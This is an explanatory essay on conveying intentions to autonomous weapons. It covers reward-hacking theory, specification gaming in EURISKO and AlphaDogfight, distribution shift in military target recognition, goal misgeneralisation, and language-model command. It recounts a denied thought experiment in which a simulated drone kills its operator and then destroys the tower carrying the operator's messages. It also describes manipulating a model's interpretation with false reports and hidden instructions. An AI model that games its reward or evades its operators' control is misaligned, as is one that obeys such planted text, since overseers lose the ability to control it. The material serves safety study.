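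*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that has to reduce the gunfire detected in a conflict zone and starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. The example mixes gaming the measure with mistaking other noises for gunfire. A clearer case of gaming would be a weapon that destroyed the microphones, since that would bring the measured gunfire to zero while the shooting continued.

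### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Theorists call the reward that developers actually write a proxy, and the one they would write if they could capture everything they want the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving the proxy can never make things worse. They compare policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and $\tilde J$ its total under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

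$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

Their simplest illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two.

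The main theorem shows that if the set of available policies includes even a small continuous range of randomised policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Neither kind of proxy helps a designer who wants to simplify the reward safely. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

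The reason is easiest to see if policies may begin with a coin flip. Suppose the two rewards never rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, and a weighted coin is used to choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. As the weight, meaning the probability of following the best policy, rises from 0 to 1, both expected scores rise steadily. Now suppose another policy, such as a cautious turret's, scores the same as the coin-flip policy with weight 0.6 under the true reward and weight 0.8 under the proxy. The coin-flip policy with weight 0.7 then scores higher than the turret's policy under the true reward and lower under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. The two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues need more geometry to extend the result to policies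 that cannot remember an initial coin flip.

When the list of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this part of the original theorem needs another condition: the policies' patterns of visits to situations and actions must not all lie on a single line. This special case is easy to exclude. If a frozen turret always gives the same output for the same input and can distinguish only finitely many situations, its policy belongs to a finite list. But training usually searches through randomised policies before producing the finished program, and the discouraging theorem applies to that search. Proving that a safe proxy exists also doesn't give developers a way to find it when they cannot write down the true reward.

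Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even two that would never arise in training, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so a turret could appear to improve until the last week of training and then become much worse at its intended task. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

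### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model how bad the outcome can get when a robot's reward mentions only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles down, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because any resources still devoted to that attribute could have raised the score.

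Their example is a website that ranks content, but the same arithmetic applies to the base. Suppose the commander cares equally about hostile drones stopped, friendly aircraft spared, ammunition saved and the safety of the town, and wants the highest total. Resources limit the sum of the squares of the four values to 100, so the best possible result is 5 on each, a total of 20. The base starts at 4 on each, a total of 16, and the reward counts only drones stopped and ammunition saved. At first the controller can use spare resources to raise both to about 5.8, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, it can raise its score only by lowering the values for friendly aircraft and the town. If those two values can fall no lower than zero, the total ends at about 14.1, below the starting 16.

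That loss is not catastrophic. The theorem needs two conditions to show that the loss can become arbitrarily large. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when further gains in each attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they use. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The safety of the town probably meets the second condition for any commander. However, the model describes a robot that optimises one fixed reward without limit, while a turret has a few hundred rounds and a range of 2 km, so the model is better evidence about which things will suffer than about how much they will suffer.

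Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is to have the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Each gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but somebody has to find a way to protect things that nobody listed. Another is for people to keep revising the reward as the situation changes. This works only if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than they can react. Developers have time to revise the reward between training runs, but not during a drone attack that lasts forty seconds.

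A reward can include every attribute people care about and still lead to a terrible outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such rewards in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. An outcome is efficient if one attribute can improve only when another gets worse. If people regard any efficient outcome as terrible, some reward of this kind will lead to it. A turret that fires at everything in the sky may be such an outcome, because it stops the most drones and any restraint would let a few more through. The firing formula carries the same risk, since its threshold approaches zero as $c$ does.

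They also prove that a reward can agree with people's values almost everywhere and still be disastrous, if it has a narrow spike at the worst possible state and the optimiser is strong enough to find that spike. Testing on a sample of situations would probably miss it. They say this construction is not particularly natural, and their theorems show only that such rewards exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

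Wang and Huang (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, calling reward hacking a structural equilibrium that no patch will remove. They model a system that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its evaluation measures. Because the score adds weight to the measured aspects, the system puts too little effort into the rest.

This follows fairly directly from their assumption that the score itself influences behaviour, and the distortion may be small even if it is inevitable. Suppose two equally important aspects of quality have diminishing, square-root returns, only one is measured, and the score and the true objective influence the system equally. In their model, the system then puts 80% of its effort into the measured aspect instead of 50%, but total quality falls by only about 5%. Their point that quality depends on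 combinations of tools is more worrying for a layered defence. Counting each device and each pair, there are up to ten things to evaluate with four devices, say a radar, a camera, a jammer and a gun, and up to 55 with ten devices.

Other researchers have recently looked for standards that a designer could meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than a reference policy. The paper's repair method rules out hacking in that sense. At the base, the reference policy could be the way the crew runs the defence now, and a turret that never does worse than that would be useful even if its reward were far from perfect. Cross and colleagues favour limiting optimisation itself, for example with quantilizers, which select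 from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

Everything above assumes that training succeeds in maximising the reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that in realistic settings it never fully does, and a system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound specification.

### Fleets, dogfights and simulators

Sometimes a designer wants a machine to game the rules, as in an early case from a war game. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a game set in the science-fiction universe of Traveller, in which players design a space fleet within a fixed budget. His program EURISKO proposed designs, tested them in simulated battles and revised its own rules of thumb, while Lenat discarded the poor ideas. Its large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships looked absurd to the other players, but it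 won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO's new fleet won again. According to Malcolm Gladwell's account in *The New Yorker* in 2009, the new fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow the others down.

Lenat wanted to win, so the fleets served his intention well, although he had not foreseen their design. But they defeated the organisers' purpose, which was to hold a contest between plausible navies. A real admiral would also care about the crews of the damaged ships, but the game awarded no points for them. Lenat later claimed about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win, so the result does not clearly show what the program could do alone.

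A similar gap appeared in the AlphaDogfight trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2020. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights, relying heavily on head-on attacks that US pilots' training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. According to a 2021 paper by Adrian Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin, whose program came second, an aircraft inflicted damage by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The programs also knew exactly where the opponent was. Those conditions made a head-on pass a good way to score, and the program had no pilot on board who could die in a collision.

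Whether this was specification gaming depends on what DARPA wanted. It was faithful to the intention if the aim was only to win the simulated fight, and some pilots might take the same shot in a real war. But if the aim was to prepare for flying near people, it left out a rule that every pilot takes for granted. When DARPA and the US Air Force moved such programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16, they had to write that rule and similar ones into the requirements. The aircraft flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, beginning with defensive manoeuvres, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA reported in 2024 that the programs had kept to the training rules and that the safety pilots on board never had to switch them off during the dogfights. The team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, which gives some idea of the work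 of making unwritten norms explicit.

Armed forces seldom publish training runs that went wrong, so the clearest documented failures come from civilian research. In the 1990s Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake landing aircraft with an arresting cable. Some applied a force so great that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These programs earned a perfect score for a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported training a program to dodge fireballs in the combat game Doom, using a simulation that a neural network had learned from the game. The program learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. This relied on errors in the simulation and did not work in the real game.

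In both cases the reward was reasonable and the fault lay in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Restricting training to a finite list of policies nearly guarantees safety when the problem is the reward, but not when it is the simulator. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan before the simulator's errors might reverse a ranking by more than a chosen margin. For a turret that practises only against simulated drones, the simulator is therefore part of the specification. If simulated drones always fly straight after a near miss, the turret may learn to fire warning bursts that help it only in the simulator.

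The incident in the best-known military story of reward hacking did not happen. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator forbade a strike. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. Newspapers reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

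The story describes a recognisable scope error, since the reward counts missile sites and omits the operator and the tower. But a program could learn this behaviour only if its simulator included the operator and the tower as things it could hit, let it try hitting them during training, and then let it keep scoring without permission to fire.

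## Learning the intention from examples

Developers who cannot write down what makes a drone hostile can collect examples instead. Suppose staff label several thousand recordings of drones, birds and aircraft, and the base's turret learns from them. Even if every label is correct, training finds only one of many patterns that reproduce the labels. If the only drones recorded near the fuel store were attacking it, "small and heading for the fuel store" fits the examples as well as "hostile" does. A turret that learned the first pattern would classify a friendly drone delivering spare parts there as hostile.

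The delivery is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Statisticians describe the training data as draws from a probability distribution over sensor readings $x$ and correct answers $y$, which they can split into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The first factor is how common each kind of object is, which changes when the turret is moved from a test range to a base beside a town. The second is how objects of each kind appear to the sensors, which changes with snow or a new camera. Training reduces the average error under the old distribution, but this doesn't guarantee a low error under a new one.

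### When hostile drones are rare

Suppose a detector raises the alarm for 95% of hostile drones and for 2% of everything else. On the test range, 5,000 of 10,000 objects are hostile, so it gives 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones, and 98% of its alarms are right. At the base, only 100 of 10,000 objects are hostile. The detector now gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, and only 32% are right. If $h$ is the hostile share, the general formula is

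$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95\,h}{0.95\,h + 0.02\,(1-h)}.$$

The detector still recognises both kinds of object as well as it did before. To make 98% of its alarms correct again, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 2% of harmless objects to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

The same change undermines the rule that the turret fires above a 95% match. Suppose that on the range, where half the objects were hostile, a 95% match meant a 95% chance that the object was hostile, or odds of 19 to 1. At the base, hostile objects start at odds of 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 19 to 99, a chance of about 16%. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common hostile drones are, but the proportion depends on the enemy and may change overnight.

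### A new angle and a cardboard box

Changes in appearance are harder to correct. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program worked first with slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile, then with data from a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

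Nobody reported measuring a 90% success rate, although the headline makes it sound as if the rate fell from 90% to 25%. Simpson did not say how many images were used or how accurate the program was under the original conditions, in which it reportedly did well. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the trial cannot show which change caused the errors. It does show that a confidence score can be very misleading, since a crew that trusted this one would have expected one wrong answer in ten and got about three in four.

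*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on the effect of viewing angle. It used synthetic aperture radar, which forms images of the ground in any weather, by day or night. Shaya trained neural networks to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart, always with the same number of images, and varied only how steeply the radar looked down. The networks scored 83–89% at the angle they had trained on. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away, and 26% when it was 45° away. Random guessing would score 2.5%, so the networks had learned something about the vehicles, but much of it held only near the original viewpoint.

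An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Squad X, a DARPA programme, developed sensors and autonomous systems to warn infantry squads of people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a test from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Marines walked in front of a detector for six days to provide training data. On the seventh, they had to touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. DARPA's Phil Root told Scharre that the detector missed all eight Marines who took part.

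The story is one official's recollection of a single day with eight people. It doesn't include the detector's success rate with Marines who simply walked, so nobody can tell how much of the failure the tricks caused. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. But the Marines could evade the detector without any technical knowledge of it, just by not looking like people walking upright, because its training data contained little else.

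### The tanks and the weather

Lecturers have for decades told a story in which an army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network gets every test picture right, then fails on a new set. Someone notices that all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

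This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story and finds no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the country and whether the tanks were Soviet, American or plywood. In some, the network had detected shadows or differences in how the film was developed. The story likely began after a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No evidence has surfaced that he was right. Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who probably gave the talk, were working on image preparation methods that remove overall brightness.

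Radar researchers have documented the same kind of error. Their standard benchmark for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other researchers had reported the problem in 2004 and 2005. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that the benchmark normally hides it because the backgrounds in the training and test images are related.

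This result shows only that a network can identify the vehicle from the ground, since a network that can also see the vehicle might ignore the ground. A network that saw only the vehicle and a square of ground around it scored 98.5%. To find out what an ordinary network uses, Shaya trained one on two simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of the 40 civilian models, and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. Networks that never saw the outer background, in training or testing, scored 31% on the cluttered scenes, so the background had contributed to the ordinary network's errors.

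Even so, hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. The vehicles' own radar appearance may change with the scene, or some misleading ground may have remained in view. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's bounding box only 45, so roughly two-thirds of the square was ground. At the base, then, cropping the picture tightly around each drone would help, but would probably not make a turret trained in the desert safe to use beside a town.

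### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers choose between trained programs largely by their test scores, which may not distinguish a good program from a bad one. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper. Many different programs fit the data and score equally well on the test, and random details of training, such as the numbers used to set the initial weights, determine which one the developers get.

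D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in those random numbers. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on pixelated pictures. The team found a similar pattern in programs that screen photographs of the retina for disease. These programs agreed on photographs from familiar cameras and differed more on those from a type of camera absent from training. If the base's supplier trained 50 turrets this way and shipped the one with the best score, its lead of a tenth of a point would not indicate how it would behave with next year's camera.

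Shaya's two networks illustrate a looser version of the problem. One was first trained on photographs and the other on about 180,000 radar images, and both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicle removed from the images, the radar-trained network scored 79% and the other 73%. The radar-trained network had therefore learned more from the ground, a difference that the equal MSTAR scores did not show.

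Developers can train several copies of a network and compare them as a partial check. Disagreement on new images is a sign that the training data fit more than one rule. Agreement is less reassuring, because when Shaya trained each network three times with different random numbers, all three copies failed to about the same degree on the unfamiliar scenes.

### From the simulator to the wrong goal

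Nobody can film thousands of real attacks on the base, so much of the turret's training has to take place in simulation. As discussed earlier, a program might exploit a simulator's errors to raise its score. Those errors can also make a recogniser less accurate on real images, because simulated images are too clean. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the size of this effect with a civilian test. Their program named dog breeds correctly in 90% of clear photographs, but in only 38% after they added artificial snow, rain, blur or blacked-out areas at varying strengths.

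A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's lighting, textures and camera positions so widely that the real world looks to the network like one more variation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues used it to train a network entirely on simulated images, and the network then located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. But developers can randomise only what they think of. If every simulated attacker heads for the fuel store, the turret will learn to defend the fuel store, however much the developers vary the weather.

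Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a turret that had learned to shoot whatever approached the fuel store would track the delivery drone smoothly and hit it with the first burst. The Marines' detector, by contrast, stopped working.

In the standard demonstration, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the program still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the program earned it only by reaching the coin, but the training levels did not distinguish getting the coin from going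 right. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less frequent.

Another 2022 experiment, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, is closer to a military formation. A program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do this by following an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed that partner too and collected penalties, even though its inputs included the reward it was receiving. A robotic vehicle that learned convoy driving behind competent leaders could likewise learn to follow any leader, and would need a bad leader in its training data to learn not to.

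A few such counterexamples aren't always enough. If the delivery drone appears in one simulated attack in 1,000, a turret that always shoots it down loses, on average, at most a thousandth of what it could gain, and imperfect training may never remove such a small loss. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proposed training a program to minimize its greatest regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score in a given situation. A method that looks for the situation with the greatest regret will keep returning to the delivery drone, however rare it is.

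They proved that a program that comes close to minimising its worst regret cannot misgeneralise in this sense, while one that comes close to maximising its average score can. In their tests on small grid worlds, ordinary domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods based on regret resisted it better, though they did not always find the ideal program. The guarantee covers only situations that the simulator can generate, so no search will find a friendly delivery if the simulator's designers never included any.

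All these experiments took place in games or simple simulated worlds, and the researchers inferred each "goal" from behaviour. The experiments are good evidence that a correct reward is not enough, but they don't show how often a military system would fail in this way.

### Recognising targets in Ukraine

Armed forces rarely publish how well their recognition software works in combat. Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a general-purpose image program on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. Without special training for this task, the program sorted the vehicles by function, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third.

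The second video's poor quality is the obvious explanation, but the sample is too small to confirm it. Pictures from one video also share a road, a season and a few vehicles, so 289 pictures amount to far fewer independent tests. The TNO team then tried an automatic method for grouping and describing the program's mistakes. It put nearly all of the second video in one group but did not mention image quality in its description, so an inspector who relied on that description would have missed the most likely cause.

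Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, according to a 2026 article in Air Force Times. The article also cites Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, for the American targeting software Maven. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account includes the test conditions, and Matviyuk's estimate may apply only to his company's drones.

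DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives a more encouraging figure, with one brigade's hit rate reportedly rising from 20% to 80% when it used a module costing about $70 from the company The Fourth Law. The data are preliminary and cover a single vendor's product. They also measure a different task, because the module keeps a drone on target over the last stretch, including when the radio link fails. Some of the improvement may therefore come from surviving jamming rather than from better vision.

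Guiding a drone over the last stretch to its target depends less on examples than recognizing targets does. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and stays locked onto it as it moves. If a pilot has picked out the target, the pilot supplies the intention, and the software doesn't need a general concept of an enemy vehicle. Such drones were still rare in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) cites an analyst who counted only 10,000 drones that definitely used AI guidance, out of nearly 2 million that Ukraine had contracted for, though she cautioned that the true total might be much higher.

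### More varied data, narrower tasks

Joshua Hughes, a legal scholar, argues that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless the software can understand context and explain its results. Context matters because a surrendering soldier may look much like one who is fighting. Besides error rates, he objects that a program may appear to work as intended while relying on the wrong features, and that people cannot readily inspect its reasoning. This makes it harder for the operator and commander to meet their legal duties to check a target, and for the official who reviews the weapon before use to assess it. Hughes does accept that such software could be lawful in some very narrow circumstances.

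MSTAR supports his point about appearances, since networks scored 99% for years on images that contained a strong background cue. But it also shows that researchers can find such a cue by hiding the vehicle and testing again, without reading the network's weights. This test offers a safeguard besides explaining every decision, but it works only if the tester has guessed what to hide.

A common reply is that more varied data will remove accidental cues. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that detectors rarely keep relying on a cue such as brightness when they are trained on images from many places and cameras, especially if developers also brighten, crop and shift the images at random. There is also some evidence that detectors can be adapted to new places. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), including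 researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, improved a standard detection score by 4–23% over detectors trained only on the original location. Hughes's claim that such techniques worked only with simple data now looks too pessimistic.

But adding data does not always help. Shaya's radar-trained network was trained on far more radar images than the other network, yet it relied more on the background. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks were trained on all 40 vehicle models at one angle, but on only 30 of them at a second angle 45° away. Accuracy on the other ten at the second angle was 9%, compared with 22% when training included no images from that angle. The networks mistook about 90% of the images of those ten models for one of the 30 included at that angle. At the base, developers who add overhead pictures of hostile drones but none of friendly ones could in the same way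 make the turret more likely to treat any drone seen from above as hostile.

Later tuning can also reduce the benefit of broad training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe, repeated tuning may fit it to that setting and make it perform worse in other places its training data covered.

The other common reply is to narrow the task. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey says operators can check a program's output when its use is narrow enough that they have a good sense of what the answer should be. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small models that run on cheap chips and that Ukrainian developers can quickly retrain as the battlefield changes. Matviyuk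 also limits the task. He considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, and his company leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

Restricting a system to narrow conditions reduces error only if somebody notices when conditions fall outside the permitted range. For radar, Shaya proposes a simple check. The viewing angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the closest angle in the training data for each possible vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The turret could apply similar limits to range, visibility and time of day. These checks depend on measurements, though, and no instrument would have measured how far a Marine under a cardboard box was from the training data.

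## Giving the intention in words

In the earlier examples, the commander gave his order by choosing a mode, a sector and a set of hours from options the turret's engineers provided. Suppose the base buys a newer system that takes orders in ordinary language, and he types, "Keep the base safe tonight, but go easy on anything near the town." The system uses a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model turns the sentence into a plan and then into commands for the radar, the jammer and the gun, though nobody has defined "safe", "go easy" or "near" for it.

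Early in 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Language models can also help prepare strikes. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official quoted in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026), says a model can report that the twenty armed people in a drone image were not there yesterday, and recommend which aircraft or artillery should strike them.

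### What the order leaves out

The model's developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then tune it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. A contractor connects it to the base's equipment and adds standing instructions. The commander's sentence comes last. If $o$ is the order, $c$ is everything else the model receives, such as the standing instructions and radar reports, and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the words of its response, then

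$$p_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid o, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, o, c).$$

The commander writes $o$ and may have some influence over $c$. When $o$ and $c$ allow several responses, the weights $\theta$ make some more likely than others. The commander did not choose these weights, which partly reflect the intentions of a software company that may have had office workers and students in mind.

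A medical example in *ALIGN* (2025) shows such a default. A medic has to decide whom to treat first, and the most badly injured patient is a thief. A model with no instructions about whose values to follow selects the thief for treatment first because of his injuries. Many medics would make the same choice, but the model's choice came from its training, and a user who disagreed would have had to know about the default to change it.

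Filling gaps also makes language models useful. The turret's original target definition treated a friendly drone with a broken transmitter as hostile. The commander can tell a language model that a delivery drone with a dead transmitter will arrive from the north around midnight, without anyone having to rewrite the program. The model has probably also learned from its training text that people don't shoot at air ambulances. The robots in Dennett's story about the frame problem lacked this kind of common sense.

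But a sensible reading of an order may still be wrong. "Go easy on anything near the town" could mean holding fire, waiting for a clearer identification of the target, or using the jammer instead of the gun. If a jammed drone drops onto the town, the commander will say he obviously didn't mean that drones should be jammed where they could fall on it.

### What soldiers already share

Under mission command, officers deliberately give incomplete orders. They set out the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and leave the method to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Prussian army and notes that it is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command. The paper also quotes Australian doctrine, which requires subordinates to use their initiative within the commander's intent when the situation changes and no new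 order arrives.

This works because the order is a small part of what a subordinate knows. A lieutenant told to keep the base safe has trained under the same rules of engagement as her commander. She may have driven through the town that morning, and last month she heard him complain about the drone that crashed near the school. If "go easy" puzzles her, she can ask. A language model may have been trained on far more military history than she has studied, but it lacks last month's conversation unless somebody puts it into the context. Developers can train a model to ask questions too, but it first has to detect that the order is ambiguous.

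Hepworth and colleagues include Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. The answer for mutual trust is no. A commander can become confident in a machine's behaviour, but the machine cannot trust the commander. The answer for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative is "yes and no", because these principles work fairly well for simple tasks, but misinterpretation is more likely in complex surroundings.

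Risk acceptance gets an unqualified yes, on the ground that machines can quantify risk and work out a course of action. That seems too generous, because calculating a 0.5% chance of hitting the medical helicopter is different from judging whether that risk is acceptable. Similarly, someone had to decide how bad a wrong shot would be before the firing threshold discussed earlier could be set.

Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want armed forces to move from controlling machines to commanding them. An enemy can jam the link that continuous control requires, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. These are good reasons to want a machine that can act on its commander's intent, but they are not evidence that current machines can do it.

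Devitt proposed a more cautious use of the same idea in *Meaningful human command* (2023), based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer say so. In an advance *control* directive, a commander works through hypothetical situations before the mission, adjusts the limits on risk, records the decisions and signs the result. The work suits someone patient who likes detail. At the base, the commander might spend an afternoon deciding what "near the town" means, which is better than leaving the model to interpret it during the mission. The directive would still not cover situations the commander hadn't thought of.

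### A proposed score for interpretation

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes testing, before deployment, how a model interprets orders. A panel of military operators writes representative instructions in the language they would use, including redirections, permissions to engage and orders to abort, and records precisely what each one means. A second team then creates misleading contexts, such as false intelligence reports, faked sensor readings or instructions hidden in the text the model reads. The model receives every instruction with and without these manipulations. Evaluators infer its interpretation from its actions and, where available, its written reasoning.

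The interpretive alignment score for $N$ instructions is

$$\text{IAS} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\left(I_i^{\text{intended}}, I_i^{\text{actual}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the intended and actual meanings, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete divergence. The procurement agency sets the minimum score for deployment.

Including manipulated surroundings is a strength, because an enemy can change how the model interprets a commander's order without altering the order itself. The average score is less helpful. A model that understands 95 out of 100 orders perfectly and gets five completely wrong scores 0.95, but so does a model that is slightly off on all 100, which might be much safer. If one of the five is an order to cease fire, the first model should never be deployed. A separate minimum score for the orders that are most dangerous to misunderstand would help.

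The formula also depends on a measure of distance between meanings, and Sahoo lists designing that measure among the framework's unsolved problems. The panel's written meanings can also omit things. If the operators forget to record that debris must not fall on the town, a model that drops debris there can still get a perfect score.

Sahoo does not report testing the score on a real model. The paper illustrates it with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.95, falls to 0.91 as an enemy feeds in false data, and would trigger an alert below 0.7. It is hard to see how anyone would compute these values mid-mission, since no panel has written down the intended meaning of an order the commander has only just given.

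### Medics and their digital doubles

DARPA's In the Moment programme has measured a different kind of match, using real people. It covers decisions on which competent experts disagree, mostly in triage (sorting casualties by priority). According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the programme aims to align algorithms with individuals or groups and find out whether people will delegate decisions to them.

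Hu and colleagues had already presented a set of triage scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), where each answer reflects a high or low level of some attribute, such as aversion to risk. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's later system, in which the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. A simple calculation then selects the option closest to the target person's profile. If a medic's profile shows a moderate preference for casualties from her own unit, the system selects the option whose rating is closest to moderate.

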